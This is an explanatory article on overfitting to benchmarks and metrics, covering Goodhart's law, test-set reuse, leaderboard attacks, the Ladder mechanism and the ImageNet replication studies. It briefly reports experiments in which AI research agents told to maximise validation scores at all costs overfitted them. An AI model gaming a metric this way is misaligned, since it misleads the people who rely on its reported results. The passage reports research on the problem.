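# Overfitting to evaluation metrics, and how far more realistic benchmarks reduce it

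## What does it mean to overfit to an evaluation metric?

Overfitting to an evaluation metric means tuning an AI system in ways that improve its score more than they improve what the score is meant to measure. The metric is the number people use to judge the system, such as the share of photographs it labels correctly or its crashes per million miles. The target is what that number stands for, such as safe driving. Evaluators can't measure safe driving directly, so they count something related to it, and developers work to improve the count. The target usually improves too, though it may improve by less, and sometimes it doesn't improve at all.

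Most of these systems learn from examples. To build one that tells cats from dogs, developers collect photographs, label each with the right answer, and run a procedure that adjusts the system's internal numbers until its output matches the labels. These photographs are the training data. A good result on them proves little, since a large enough system can memorise them, so developers hold back a separate batch, the test data, and compute the metric on that. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a metric and a scoring procedure, which lets different groups compare their systems on equal terms. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to land surveying, where a mark cut into a surface served as the reference point for measuring heights.

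*Are We Learning Yet?*, by Liao, Taori and colleagues, traces the habit of comparing systems this way to the 1980s, when a shared repository of datasets and some competitions sponsored by American government agencies made it popular. Developers have good reasons to tune to a score. Benchmarks are cheap to run and help them decide quickly which of two versions to keep. Eriksson and colleagues, who reviewed about 100 studies critical of benchmarks, write that high scores also attract customers and investors, and cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to do well on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI. Scores matter for regulation too, because the European Union's AI Act uses benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

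Economists and social scientists encountered this problem long before machine learning researchers did. In the early 1970s, central banks began to guide policy by whichever measure of the money supply had best tracked incomes and inflation. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, worst of all for the measures the banks had chosen. The British economist Charles Goodhart concluded in a conference paper that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia credits that paper with the first reference to Goodhart's law. In *Goodhart’s law* (2018), Goodhart describes the law as "a humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation.

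Around the same time, the American psychologist Donald Campbell formulated what is now called Campbell's law. He argued that the more a public statistic influences decisions about society, the more people will try to corrupt it and the more it will distort what it was supposed to monitor. One of his examples was a school programme in Texarkana that paid contractors according to pupils' gains on a test. The contractors responded by teaching the answers to questions on that test.

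Goodhart's law is about a correlation that stops holding, and Campbell's law adds that the thing being measured is also damaged. There are several mechanisms by which this can happen, and neither law specifies one.

### Two kinds of overfitting

In textbooks, overfitting usually means memorising the training data. An overfitted model that classifies photographs of cats and dogs gets nearly every training photograph right but many new ones wrong, because it has learned incidental details of the training set, such as the sofa behind one particular cat. This is easy to detect with test data, since the model's test score is much lower than its high training score.

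Overfitting to the metric happens across the whole development process, including the choices people make, rather than in the training of a single model. Suppose a team builds fifty versions of the system, runs them all on the test photographs and keeps the best. None of the versions trained on those photographs, but the team used them to pick the winner, which probably owes some of its lead to suiting those photographs in particular. Other teams then borrow the winning design and build fifty more versions. The test score can't reveal this overfitting, because the process is fitting that same score. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, describes the same drift across a research field. As groups compete on a popular benchmark, they develop techniques that suit it especially well, which can happen without anyone cheating.

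### Three gaps between score and target

It helps to split the difference between score and target into parts. Take four numbers on the same scale from 0 to 100. S is the system's score on the benchmark's own test items. N is the score it would get on new items of the same kind. U is its score, by the same metric, on the data it meets in use. T is how well it does at what the evaluator actually wants. Then:

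S − T = (S − N) + (N − U) + (U − T)

N and U cancel out, so the equation holds whatever the numbers are. It is useful because the three bracketed terms have different causes and remedies. S − N is the test-set gap, the part of the score that comes from fitting those particular items. N − U is the distribution gap, which arises because the benchmark's data differ from the data in use. U − T is the construct gap, the difference between what the metric measures and what people want, and it remains even when every item comes from real use.

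In an invented example, a company sells an app that identifies the animal in a photograph as a cat or a dog, and pet owners rely on it when they choose a flea treatment. The app scores 95% on a benchmark. It scores 94% on new photographs that the company gathers from the same websites and labels using the same instructions, but 85% on the photographs that users send in, many of which are dark or blurred.

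Plain accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but some of the app's mistakes are more serious than others. Some flea treatments for dogs are poisonous to cats, so mistaking a cat for a dog could kill the cat. Suppose 5 of the 15 mistakes in every 100 users' photographs are of this kind, and the evaluator counts each of them as three ordinary mistakes. The app then loses 10 + 15 = 25 points and scores 75.

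| Measurement | Score | Gap that opens at this step |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own photographs | 95 | |
| New photographs of the same kind | 94 | Test-set gap: 1 |
| Users' photographs, plain accuracy | 85 | Distribution gap: 9 |
| Users' photographs, dangerous mistakes counted three times | 75 | Construct gap: 10 |

The benchmark score exceeds the target by 20 points, and only one of those points comes from fitting the particular test photographs. Even that point might be luck, because with 1,000 photographs in each set, chance alone often produces a one-point difference. The last row depends on a judgement about how serious a dangerous mistake is. If a vet counted one as ten ordinary mistakes, the app would score 40 and the construct gap would be 45.

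Overfitting is growth in the gap between a system's benchmark score and its performance in real use. A gap alone doesn't show overfitting, because a benchmark can differ from real use from the start, and every system might lose the same ten points for that reason without anyone having tuned anything. Suppose last year's version of the app scored 90 on the benchmark and 74 on the weighted measure, and this year's version scores 95 and 75. The benchmark score rose by five points but the weighted measure rose by only one, so the other four points are overfitting.

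Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) use a similar decomposition in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, and saw accuracy fall by 11 to 14 percentage points. They split the difference between a model's error on the old and new test sets into three gaps. Their adaptivity gap is the difference between error on the old test set and error on the whole population of images it represents, so it matches the test-set gap. Their distribution gap is narrower in scope than the one in the pet example, because it compares the original population with a replica that the researchers had tried to make identical, whereas the app's nine-point gap is between a benchmark and the app's users. Their generalization gap is the random sampling error in the new test set, which for 10,000 images is at most about one point either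 way at 95% confidence. They have no construct gap, because they applied the same metric to both test sets and did not need to ask whether accuracy was the right one.

Evaluation researchers already had terms for much of this. Liao and colleagues reviewed 107 survey papers and divided benchmark failures into problems of internal and external validity. Internal validity concerns whether a result holds up within a single benchmark. Its problems include fitting a test set through repeated use, inconsistent code, and weak baselines. External validity concerns whether progress on the benchmark carries over to other problems. When it doesn't, they blame either the dataset or the metric, which roughly correspond to the distribution gap and the construct gap. One example of a metric at fault is BLEU, an automatic formula that researchers often use to score translations because human judges are slow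 and expensive. Its rankings sometimes contradict human rankings.

The construct gap takes its name from a term in social science. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines a construct as a theoretical quantity that nobody can measure directly, as they could a person's height. Mathematical reasoning is an example. The benchmark GSM8K uses grade-school word problems as a proxy for it, and a scorer checks whether the final answer matches exactly. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics but are more doubtful when people treat the result as a measure of "logical reasoning". For a construct like this, there is no T to put into the equation. Researchers can only check indirectly, for instance by asking whether several tests of mathematical reasoning rank systems alike, and whether those rankings differ from rankings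 on tests of other abilities. Road safety is much easier to check, since people can at least count crashes.

### Shortcuts and contamination

A shortcut is a cue or strategy that lets a system score well on a benchmark without the ability the benchmark is supposed to test. Liao and colleagues retell the case of systems trained to spot a collapsed lung in X-ray images, which were very accurate on the benchmark. Most of the positive training images showed patients already being treated with a chest drain, a tube plainly visible on an X-ray, and the systems were detecting the tube. When investigators filtered out the images with drains, performance on the clinically relevant cases fell by more than 20%.

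The shortcut fails on patients who still need a diagnosis, the ones the system would be useful for, because they have no drain yet. Fresh test data from the same wards would not have revealed this failure, which comes from the distribution gap between the test X-rays and those of undiagnosed patients. A hospital could have gathered thousands of new X-rays from those wards, kept them secret, and obtained the same high score, because the drains would have been in those images too.

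Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in a model's training data, by contrast widens the test-set gap. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Narayanan and Kapoor gave GPT-4 problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. The model regularly solved easy problems that had appeared on the site before 5 September 2021, but it solved none of the easy problems that appeared later. Because the later problems were of much the same kind, the comparison comes close to measuring the test-set gap directly, and the gap was nearly the whole score. Contamination can also arise without web scraping. In CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small images, 10% of the test images had duplicates in the training set, and Liao and colleagues report that removing them lowered performance by up to 14% in relative terms.

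### What makes a benchmark realistic

Realism is how closely a benchmark's inputs, tasks, scoring and consequences match those of real use. On inputs, Bean and colleagues point to AIME, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators and therefore uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A language model's result on AIME would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

The task is what the system has to do with the inputs. Language models have taken professional exams, but Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted by Eriksson and colleagues, objected that "it's not like a lawyer's job is to answer bar exam questions all day". Bean and colleagues found complete real-world tasks, such as writing a correct database query from a request in ordinary language, in fewer than 10% of the benchmarks they reviewed. About a third used partly real tasks, such as shopping requests from real people on a mock website,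 and 40.7% used at least some tasks that their developers had constructed for the benchmark.

Scoring was more uniform, with 81.3% of the benchmarks using exact matching for at least part of the score. Exact matching is easy to automate but poorly suited to work that can be done well in many ways. Free-text answers are closer to real use, but they cost more to mark.

On most benchmarks, a wrong answer has few consequences. It lowers the score by a fraction of a percentage point and doesn't change the next item. When a car drifts towards the kerb, however, the error changes the situation it has to handle next, and someone may get hurt.

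A benchmark can be realistic in one of these respects and artificial in the rest. If the pet company released a new test consisting entirely of users' photographs but still scored it by plain accuracy, it would close the nine-point distribution gap and leave the ten-point construct gap unchanged. Once the photographs were public, developers could tune to them or accidentally train on them, as they could with the old ones. Real inputs should therefore shrink the distribution gap and real scoring should shrink the construct gap, but shrinking the test-set gap probably requires fresh or secret data. These expectations follow only from the definitions, so we still need evidence of which gaps realism reduces in practice.

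## How does repeated testing on the same data inflate a score?

When a team picks its best model by test score, as the team with fifty versions did, we can use simple statistics to estimate how inflated the winner's score is likely to be. Suppose a model labels 90% of all photographs of some kind correctly, and a team tests it on 10,000 of them. The score will rarely be exactly 90%, because the share of photographs the model gets wrong varies slightly from sample to sample. The typical size of this random deviation, called the standard error, is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000) = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points.

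One such test is about as likely to come out too high as too low. Now suppose the team tests 100 models, all exactly 90% accurate and with independent errors, and picks the one with the highest score. Most of the scores fall between 89.4% and 90.6%. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve averages about 2.5 standard errors above the middle, so the chosen model will score about 90.75%, three quarters of a point too high. On 10,000 new photographs, it would probably fall back to about 90%.

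The inflation grows slowly with the number of models. The best of 10 would score about 0.5 points too high, and the best of 1,000 about 1 point. The number of test items matters more. With 500 photographs instead of 10,000, the standard error would be 1.3 points and the best of 100 models would score about 3.4 points too high. If the models differ in quality, the inflation is smaller, because a clearly better model ranks first whether or not it is lucky.

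### Fixed and adaptive testing

The team could have listed its 100 models before seeing any scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives the standard guarantee for such a fixed list. If the team tests k models on n items, the probability that any score is wrong by more than ε is at most 2k · exp(−2nε²). So with 95% confidence, every score is within √(ln(40k) / 2n) of its true value. For 10,000 items, that is 2.0 points for 100 models and 2.5 points for 10,000 models. (These figures are larger than 0.75 because they have to hold 95% of the time and at any accuracy, whereas 0.75 is an average for models that are 90% accurate.) Leaving out constants, the worst error grows like √(log k / n).

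However, developers seldom work from a fixed list. They look at a score, change the model and test again, so each new model depends on the earlier scores and, through them, on the test items. The guarantee doesn't cover this process, which statisticians call adaptive testing, because the proof requires the items to be a random sample chosen independently of the model. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) connects the problem to unreliable findings in other sciences, where researchers also choose each analysis after seeing the results of the previous one.

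In the worst case, the error under adaptive testing grows like √(k/n), compared with √(log k/n) for a fixed list of models. When a team goes from 100 models to 10,000, log k doubles, so with a fixed list it needs twice as many test items to keep the worst-case error the same. With adaptive testing, it could need 100 times as many.

### Climbing a leaderboard by guessing

Blum and Hardt showed that someone who knows nothing about the task can reach this worst case. Their setting was Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests. Contestants get the test items without the answers and submit their predictions. During the contest, a public leaderboard shows how well each submission did on one part of the test set. The final ranking, called the private leaderboard, uses the other part.

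Suppose a contest has only yes-or-no questions, and its public leaderboard uses 4,000 of them while a private leaderboard uses others. A contestant submits 500 lists of random guesses, each of which gets about 50% right, give or take 0.8 percentage points. The contestant discards the lists that scored below 50% on the public leaderboard and keeps the other 250 or so, which average about 50.6%. For each question, the contestant then takes the majority answer among the remaining lists. This adds up their slight advantages on the public questions and cancels much of the randomness, so the combined list would score about 58% on the public leaderboard. It would still score about 50% on the private leaderboard, because none of the scores the contestant saw depended on those questions.

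The gain from this method grows like √(k/n). The method is barely adaptive, because the 500 lists are independent of each other and only the final one uses any scores. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, with 4,000 of the 12,000 answers public, the public score kept improving with more submissions, while accuracy on the other 8,000 stayed near chance. Kaggle limited how often contestants could submit and rounded scores to five decimal places. That rounding was too fine to give real protection, since it would need to be coarser than about 1/√n, which is 1.6 points for 4,000 answers.

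### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder mechanism, limits what contestants learn from each submission. If a submission beats the best score so far by more than a set margin, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise the displayed score stays the same, and the contestant learns only that the submission wasn't a clear improvement.

This works because it limits how many different sequences of responses a contestant could see. With a margin of one point, the record can improve at most about 100 times. Anyone who knew the contestant's strategy could therefore list every possible sequence in advance, along with the model the contestant would submit after each response. The list would be long but fixed, so the guarantee for fixed lists covers every model on it. The error in the best score is then at most of the order of (log(kn) / n)^(1/3).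 The cube root is a worse rate than the square root for a fixed list, but k again appears only inside the logarithm. A smaller margin would show progress in finer steps but allow more sequences, and balancing these two effects gives the cube root.

Blum and Hardt also tested a version of the Ladder that sets its margin automatically, using the standard error of the difference between the new submission and the record holder. Even when they adapted the coin-flip attack to work better against this version, the inflation was no more than one would expect from the best-scoring of k random lists. They also reran a real contest with 1,785 submissions, and the rankings were nearly the same as Kaggle's. Because that contest had little overfitting, the rerun mainly shows that the Ladder does not distort rankings that are already reliable.

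*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) lowered the guaranteed error from the order of 1/n^(1/3) to 1/n^0.4 by adding randomness. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the test data the mechanism needs grow in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds, and *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a flaw in the mechanism that lets contestants overfit severely when the test set is small.

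### Why practice is milder than the worst case

Even after years of heavy use of ImageNet's test images, models that did better on them also did better on newly collected ones. If √(k/n) described score inflation in ordinary research, the old images should have become nearly useless by then. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why they didn't, which can all be true.

Blum and Hardt suggested that ordinary developers behave as if they were using the Ladder. A developer who uses the scores only to check whether the latest model clearly beats the previous best gets the same protection against overfitting as a contestant who never sees the rest of the information in them.

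That protection may be weaker when a benchmark reports many scores. Allouah and Duchi (2026) point out in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that which model is best then depends on how much weight a user gives each task, so many more submissions count as a new best. They attacked four collections of language-model tests with a version of the coin-flip method. Each submission was a random rule for sending each question to one of two language models, and the final submission combined the rules by majority vote.

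When the leaderboard revealed only new overall records, one attack in ten inflated the best score by more than 4.1 points, on average across the four collections. When it revealed the task-by-task scores of every submission that no earlier one had dominated, that figure rose to 8.4 points. The attacks used up to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi do not settle how often the same problem arises in ordinary development.

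Another explanation is that the models make many of the same errors. If 100 models made exactly the same errors, they would get the same score, and picking the highest would not inflate it. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and found that, on average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images. If equally accurate models had made their errors independently, the figure would have been 62%.

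Mania and colleagues then calculated how many models one could test on 50,000 images and still be 95% confident that every score was within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. The standard guarantee allows about 257,000 models with typical ImageNet accuracy, and accounting for the models' similarity allows about four times as many. Both figures assume that developers choose the models in advance.

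The number of possible answers also affects how easily repeated testing inflates a score. On 50,000 yes-or-no items, a list of random guesses gets 25,000 right, give or take 112. On 50,000 images with 1,000 possible labels, it gets 50 right, give or take 7. A lucky list in the second case therefore has only a few extra correct labels for an attacker to build on. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved that with m possible labels, the number of submissions needed for a given inflation grows at least in proportion to m.

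Real attackers can do better than random guessing by starting from a good model and considering only its two most likely labels for each image, which makes the problem close to a yes-or-no choice again. Even so, the best attack that Feldman and colleagues devised against ImageNet gained only about 3 points from 5,000 submissions.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested whether successful strategies are short. They used AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude to do machine-learning research. One agent searched for good models by checking scores on validation data, which developers set aside for comparing versions so that they can save the test data for the end. Another agent summarised the winning strategy in at most 32 tokens, or word fragments. A third rebuilt the model from that summary and the training data, without access to the validation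 data.

Across eight datasets, the rebuilt models largely matched the originals. Since 32 tokens can hold little information about the quirks of thousands of validation items, most of the original performance must have come from choices that also work on new data. The searching agents also did at least as well when the researchers replaced their scores with a single bit, "improved" or "not improved".

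When Bertran and colleagues gave agents direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints. These gaps disappeared when a new agent rebuilt the models from short summaries.

### The record of Kaggle contests

Kaggle's public and private leaderboards provide a natural experiment because the site usually splits one pool of test items between them at random. Any systematic drop from the public score to the private score is therefore close to a pure test-set gap. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the two scores in 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

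Roelofs and colleagues found little overfitting. Thirty-four of these contests used plain accuracy, and in most of those the average difference between public and private scores was within two points and about as likely to be negative as positive. Five contests had larger drops, but all five had defects. One had not split its items randomly, another drew its data from only seven people, and the other three had public or private test sets of 90 to 209 items. In the four contests with the most submissions (up to 35,247), the gap among the top tenth of submissions was at most about one point. They did see more small gaps than chance would produce, especially near the top. They suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for a test set.

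Averages like these can hide individual cases. In a contest to detect signs of the Higgs boson in particle-collision data, the team that led the public leaderboard finished eighth on the private one. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team said it had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, and its results had a sharp peak on the public data but not on the private data. *MLE-bench* (2024), a benchmark that has AI agents enter old Kaggle contests, compares the agents' results with the private leaderboard because its developers found that submissions sometimes overfit the public one.

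### What happens when everyone tunes on the test set

Kaggle contestants can't see their private scores until the competition ends, but in published research, developers often tune and report on the same items. The official answers for some test sets are secret, so researchers report scores on the validation set, which they also use to choose their settings. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) lists well-known examples, including the language models BERT and RoBERTa, and measures how much the practice inflates scores.

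They studied hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as the size of each adjustment during training. They tested eight model designs on each of five benchmarks, with 30 runs for each combination. In each run, they made a new random split of the data into training, validation and test items, trained 30 models with randomly chosen hyperparameters, and recorded each model's accuracy on the validation and test items. An honest developer would pick the model with the best validation score, while a developer who tunes on the test set would pick the one with the best test score. The gain from tuning on the test set is the difference between these two models' test scores. In total, they trained 36,000 models.

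| Benchmark | Task | Test items | Average gain, lowest to highest of eight designs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs in ten classes | about 11,040 | 0.08 to 0.18 |
| CoLA | Is this sentence grammatical? | about 1,763 | 0.20 to 0.85 |
| MRPC | Do these two sentences mean the same? | about 750 | 0.99 to 1.58 |
| MNIST-1D | Simplified digits as one-dimensional signals | about 736 | 0.72 to 1.56 |
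| RTE | Does one sentence follow from another? | about 509 | 1.26 to 2.81 |

The gains are largest on small test sets, as expected from selecting the highest score, but they are smaller than they would be if the models were equally good and made independent errors. In that case, the best of 30 models would gain about 4 points on RTE and about half a point on CIFAR-10. The actual average gains were 1.8 and 0.12 points. Some hyperparameters really are better than others, so the two developers often make the same choice. On CIFAR-10, they picked equally good models in 48% of runs, nearly always the same model, and tuning on the test set gained nothing in those runs.

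Fregonara and colleagues also checked the CIFAR-10 gain on 2,000 new images that Recht and colleagues had collected to resemble the original test images. Models chosen without using the original test set averaged 86.16% on the new images and models tuned on it averaged 86.12%, so the gain was specific to the original test images.

Tuning every design on the test set barely affected the rankings. The top design stayed the same on all five benchmarks, and the whole order stayed the same on three. On MRPC and CoLA, one pair of neighbouring designs swapped places, but their scores were so close that random variation between runs could easily have caused the swap. Test-tuning raised all the designs' scores by similar amounts, so comparisons between them remained informative even though every score was too high.

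Rankings changed much more when only one design was tuned on the test set. The researchers tuned each design in turn this way and compared it with rivals tuned without the test set. Eighteen of the 40 designs moved up the rankings, compared with 2 of 40 when every design was tuned on the test set. Readers of a leaderboard often can't tell which entries were tuned on the test items, and a new model that wasn't could rank below an older one that is no better.

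Fregonara and colleagues call the inflation mild partly because, in 35 of the 40 combinations, it was smaller than the ordinary variation in accuracy between runs. That comparison somewhat understates the problem. Random variation averages out over many runs, but the gain from test-tuning is never negative, so averaging doesn't remove it.

The study's main limit is that random search is a weak way to exploit a test set. It chooses each configuration without regard to earlier scores, so it is much closer to testing a fixed list than to the adaptive worst case. Most of the experiments also stopped at 30 configurations. The gain remained small when the researchers tried 100 on a single MNIST-1D design with a larger test set, but they did not test methods that learn from earlier scores.

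Other work suggests that such methods overfit more. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) describes a comparison by Schröder and colleagues on 64 datasets. Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier scores to decide what to try next, produced a larger gap between validation and test results than random search did, although its models did slightly better on the test data.

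Schneider and colleagues reanalysed a large collection of published tuning runs to see whether tuning to a validation score leads developers to choose worse models. They looked at runs in which tuning had at some point improved performance on unseen data at least slightly. About 60% of these runs kept all of the improvement. In about 10%, the configuration that ended up with the best validation score did worse on unseen data than the first one tried. Selecting on validation data can therefore overstate how good a model is, and occasionally it also leads developers to discard a better model.

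Automated research makes long adaptive searches much easier to run. *AIRA_2* (2026) attributes part of AI research agents' overfitting to using the same validation data both to guide the search and to choose the final submission. It cites earlier experiments in which agents' medal rate in Kaggle contests rose by 9 to 13 percentage points when the experimenters chose the final submission by its test score instead of its validation score. Some of that increase is itself inflation, because choosing a submission by its test score makes it look better than it is.

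### Why realistic items don't prevent it

The formulas for selection inflation depend on the number of models, the number of test items and the models' accuracy, but not on where the items came from. Suppose the company with the cat-and-dog app replaces its benchmark with 1,000 photographs from real users, then tests 100 versions that are all 85% accurate on such photographs. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 2.8 points too high. A company that tests many variants in private and publishes only the best result gets the same kind of inflation. Realistic items could even increase inflation, because they often cost more to collect and mark, which can lead to a smaller test set.

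The remedy is to score the chosen model on items that were not used to choose it. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends that contests judge entrants only on test examples for which the organisers have never reported any accuracy. The same rule applies to photographs from real users. The first score on a fresh batch is unbiased, but once the company uses that batch to decide which version to keep, it needs a new batch to get another unbiased score.

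## What did ImageNet and CIFAR-10 show about overfitting to a benchmark?

Image classification is the best-studied case of benchmark reuse. For about a decade, researchers competed to raise their scores on two collections of labelled photographs, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Others then built new test sets to measure how much of the improvement was real. Scores on the new sets were much lower, but mostly for reasons other than repeated testing on the original ones.

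### What the scores measure

The most widely used version of ImageNet dates from a 2012 competition and contains more than a million images in 1,000 classes. Its creators took the classes from WordNet, a database that organises English words by meaning, and searched several engines for images of each one. They then hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to check the results. As Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues explain in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), each worker saw a description of one class with a grid of candidate images, and selected every image that contained an object of that class. An image entered the dataset if a convincing majority of workers selected it.

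CIFAR-10 is much smaller. It has 60,000 colour images in ten classes, such as cats, frogs and trucks, and each image is only 32 by 32 pixels. Its creators paid students to label the images.

Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which a model's first guess matches the label. Top-5 accuracy, which the ImageNet competition used, is the share for which any of the model's top five guesses matches. Neither metric measures how serious a mistake is. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, and confusing two of them lowers a model's score as much as mistaking a terrier for a church.

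Images with several objects are another problem, because a model can make five plausible guesses and still miss the label. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives the example of a dog sitting on a street, for which a model might guess two kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign. Top-5 accuracy can also be too lenient. ImageNet has five classes of turtle, and Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, notes that a model could list all five for every turtle and be right each time without telling them apart.

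The scores are also a poor measure of how well models recognize objects in unusual views. Most of the images are photographs that people chose to share online, and Barbu, Mayo and colleagues argue in *ObjectNet* (2019) that such photographs under-represent many backgrounds, angles and lighting conditions.

### Rebuilding the test sets

By the late 2010s, researchers had tested models on the same images for nearly ten years, and had often tuned settings on them directly. To find out how much this had inflated the scores, Recht and colleagues repeated the procedures that had produced the original test sets. For ImageNet, they rebuilt the validation set, because most papers had used it both to develop models and to report results. They searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for images uploaded in roughly the same years as the originals, and gave Mechanical Turk workers instructions and image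 grids similar to those used the first time. For CIFAR-10, they drew on the same larger collection of tiny images as the original, and two of the researchers did the labelling that students had done before. The new test sets contained 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. Its top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress.

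If test-set reuse had caused these drops, they should have been larger for later models, which came out of more rounds of tuning on the same images. In fact they were smaller. AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 competition, lost 12.5 points on ImageNet, while the best 2018 model lost 10.7. On CIFAR-10, a method from before the neural-network era lost 12.5 points and the newest model lost 2.9. The old and new scores lay close to a straight line on both benchmarks:

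ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

A model that scored ten points higher than another on the old ImageNet images typically scored about eleven points higher on the new ones. Overfitting would have made the gap smaller on the new images than on the old ones.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably harder to classify. To test this, they assembled three new ImageNet sets from the same pool of correctly labelled Flickr photographs. The sets differed in selection frequency, the share of workers who picked an image as an example of its class. Images that nearly everyone picks tend to be clear and typical. The average selection frequency in the original validation set was 0.71.

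| How the researchers chose the new images | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| To match the selection frequencies of the originals | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Any image with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| The ten most-selected images in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The headline result comes from the set in the first row. Choosing clearer photographs raised the average score by about 14 points, more than the drop, although the models had never seen any of these images.

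A simple mathematical model from the same study illustrates how harder images could also produce the straight line. Give each classifier a skill s, and let the difficulty of the images follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Suppose the chance of labelling an image correctly is Φ(s − difficulty), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Averaging over all the images gives

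accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Raising μ lowers every classifier's score but keeps the more skilful ones ahead. For example, two classifiers with values of 1.0 and 0.2 inside Φ score 84% and 58%. On images difficult enough to lower both values inside Φ by 0.35, they score 74% and 44%. The better classifier loses 10 points and the weaker one 14, much as in the real results, even though neither was tuned to the test.

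This example also shows a weakness in the argument from the slope, because a harder test can spread classifiers further apart, which could hide a modest amount of extra overfitting in the later ones. Recht and colleagues acknowledge another possibility, that reuse might have inflated every model's score by about the same amount. Ruling that out would require new images known to come from exactly the same distribution, and nobody set any aside when building ImageNet.

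### Why the new images were harder

The main ImageNet replica was meant to match the original in selection frequency, yet its images were much harder. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues traced most of the drop in accuracy to noise in the matching (*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, 2020).

Suppose eight of ten workers select a photograph. With a larger group of workers, the share might be 70% or 90%. If the photograph came from Flickr search results, which include many doubtful images, 70% is more likely. For an ImageNet photograph, 90% is more likely, because ImageNet's creators had already filtered out most doubtful images. Matching photographs by their votes therefore pairs clear old images from ImageNet with less clear new ones from Flickr.

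Engstrom and colleagues showed both sets to new workers, 40 for each image. On average, workers selected the original images 85.2% of the time and the replica images 80.7% of the time, although the first count had put the replica slightly ahead. When the researchers repeated the matching with fewer votes per image, which should make the bias worse, the accuracy drop grew from 12 points with ten votes to 14 with five.

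They then estimated how models would have scored if the two sets had matched. Reweighting the new images by the 40-worker frequencies cut the drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Frequencies based on 40 votes are still noisy, and a statistical model that allowed for the remaining noise reduced the drop to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. The study could not determine how much of that 3.6-point drop came from test-set reuse and how much came from other differences between the old and new images.

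Reuse of the test set probably explains little of the CIFAR-10 drop either. Fregonara and colleagues gained only about a tenth of a point by tuning on the test images, although their random search was a mild form of tuning.

### ObjectNet

Whereas Recht and colleagues tried to change only the particular images, Barbu and colleagues aimed to change how the objects looked. They paid 5,982 Mechanical Turk workers to photograph objects in their own homes. Instructions on the workers' phones named an object and specified one of four types of room, one of 50 rotations and one of three viewpoints. The researchers chose these conditions at random, so a chair might end up on its side in a bathroom. The phone showed the required pose using a plain rectangular block, because a picture of a chair might have nudged workers towards typical chairs.

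About half the photographs failed the checks, many because workers had photographed a picture on a screen. The final set, ObjectNet, has 50,000 images of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet classes. Barbu and colleagues tested six leading models dating from 2012 to 2018 on those 113 classes, and accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on the same classes in ImageNet. In a preliminary test, seven people recognised about 95% of the objects.

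The controls explain much of the drop. The accuracy of ResNet-152, a widely used 2016 model, differed between the best and worst conditions by about 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. When Barbu and colleagues kept only the favourable conditions, accuracy mostly returned to ImageNet levels. They concluded that models had been using the typical settings and poses in their training photographs as shortcuts.

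The ObjectNet paper also tested whether training on a few of the dataset's images would fix the problem. Other researchers had found that training on eight images per class raised accuracy by about 37 points on average across 11 other datasets. On ObjectNet's shared classes, eight images per class raised ResNet-152's accuracy from 29% to 39%, and 64 per class raised it only to 50%. Models could not improve quickly by learning a new set of typical settings, because ObjectNet has far fewer of them.

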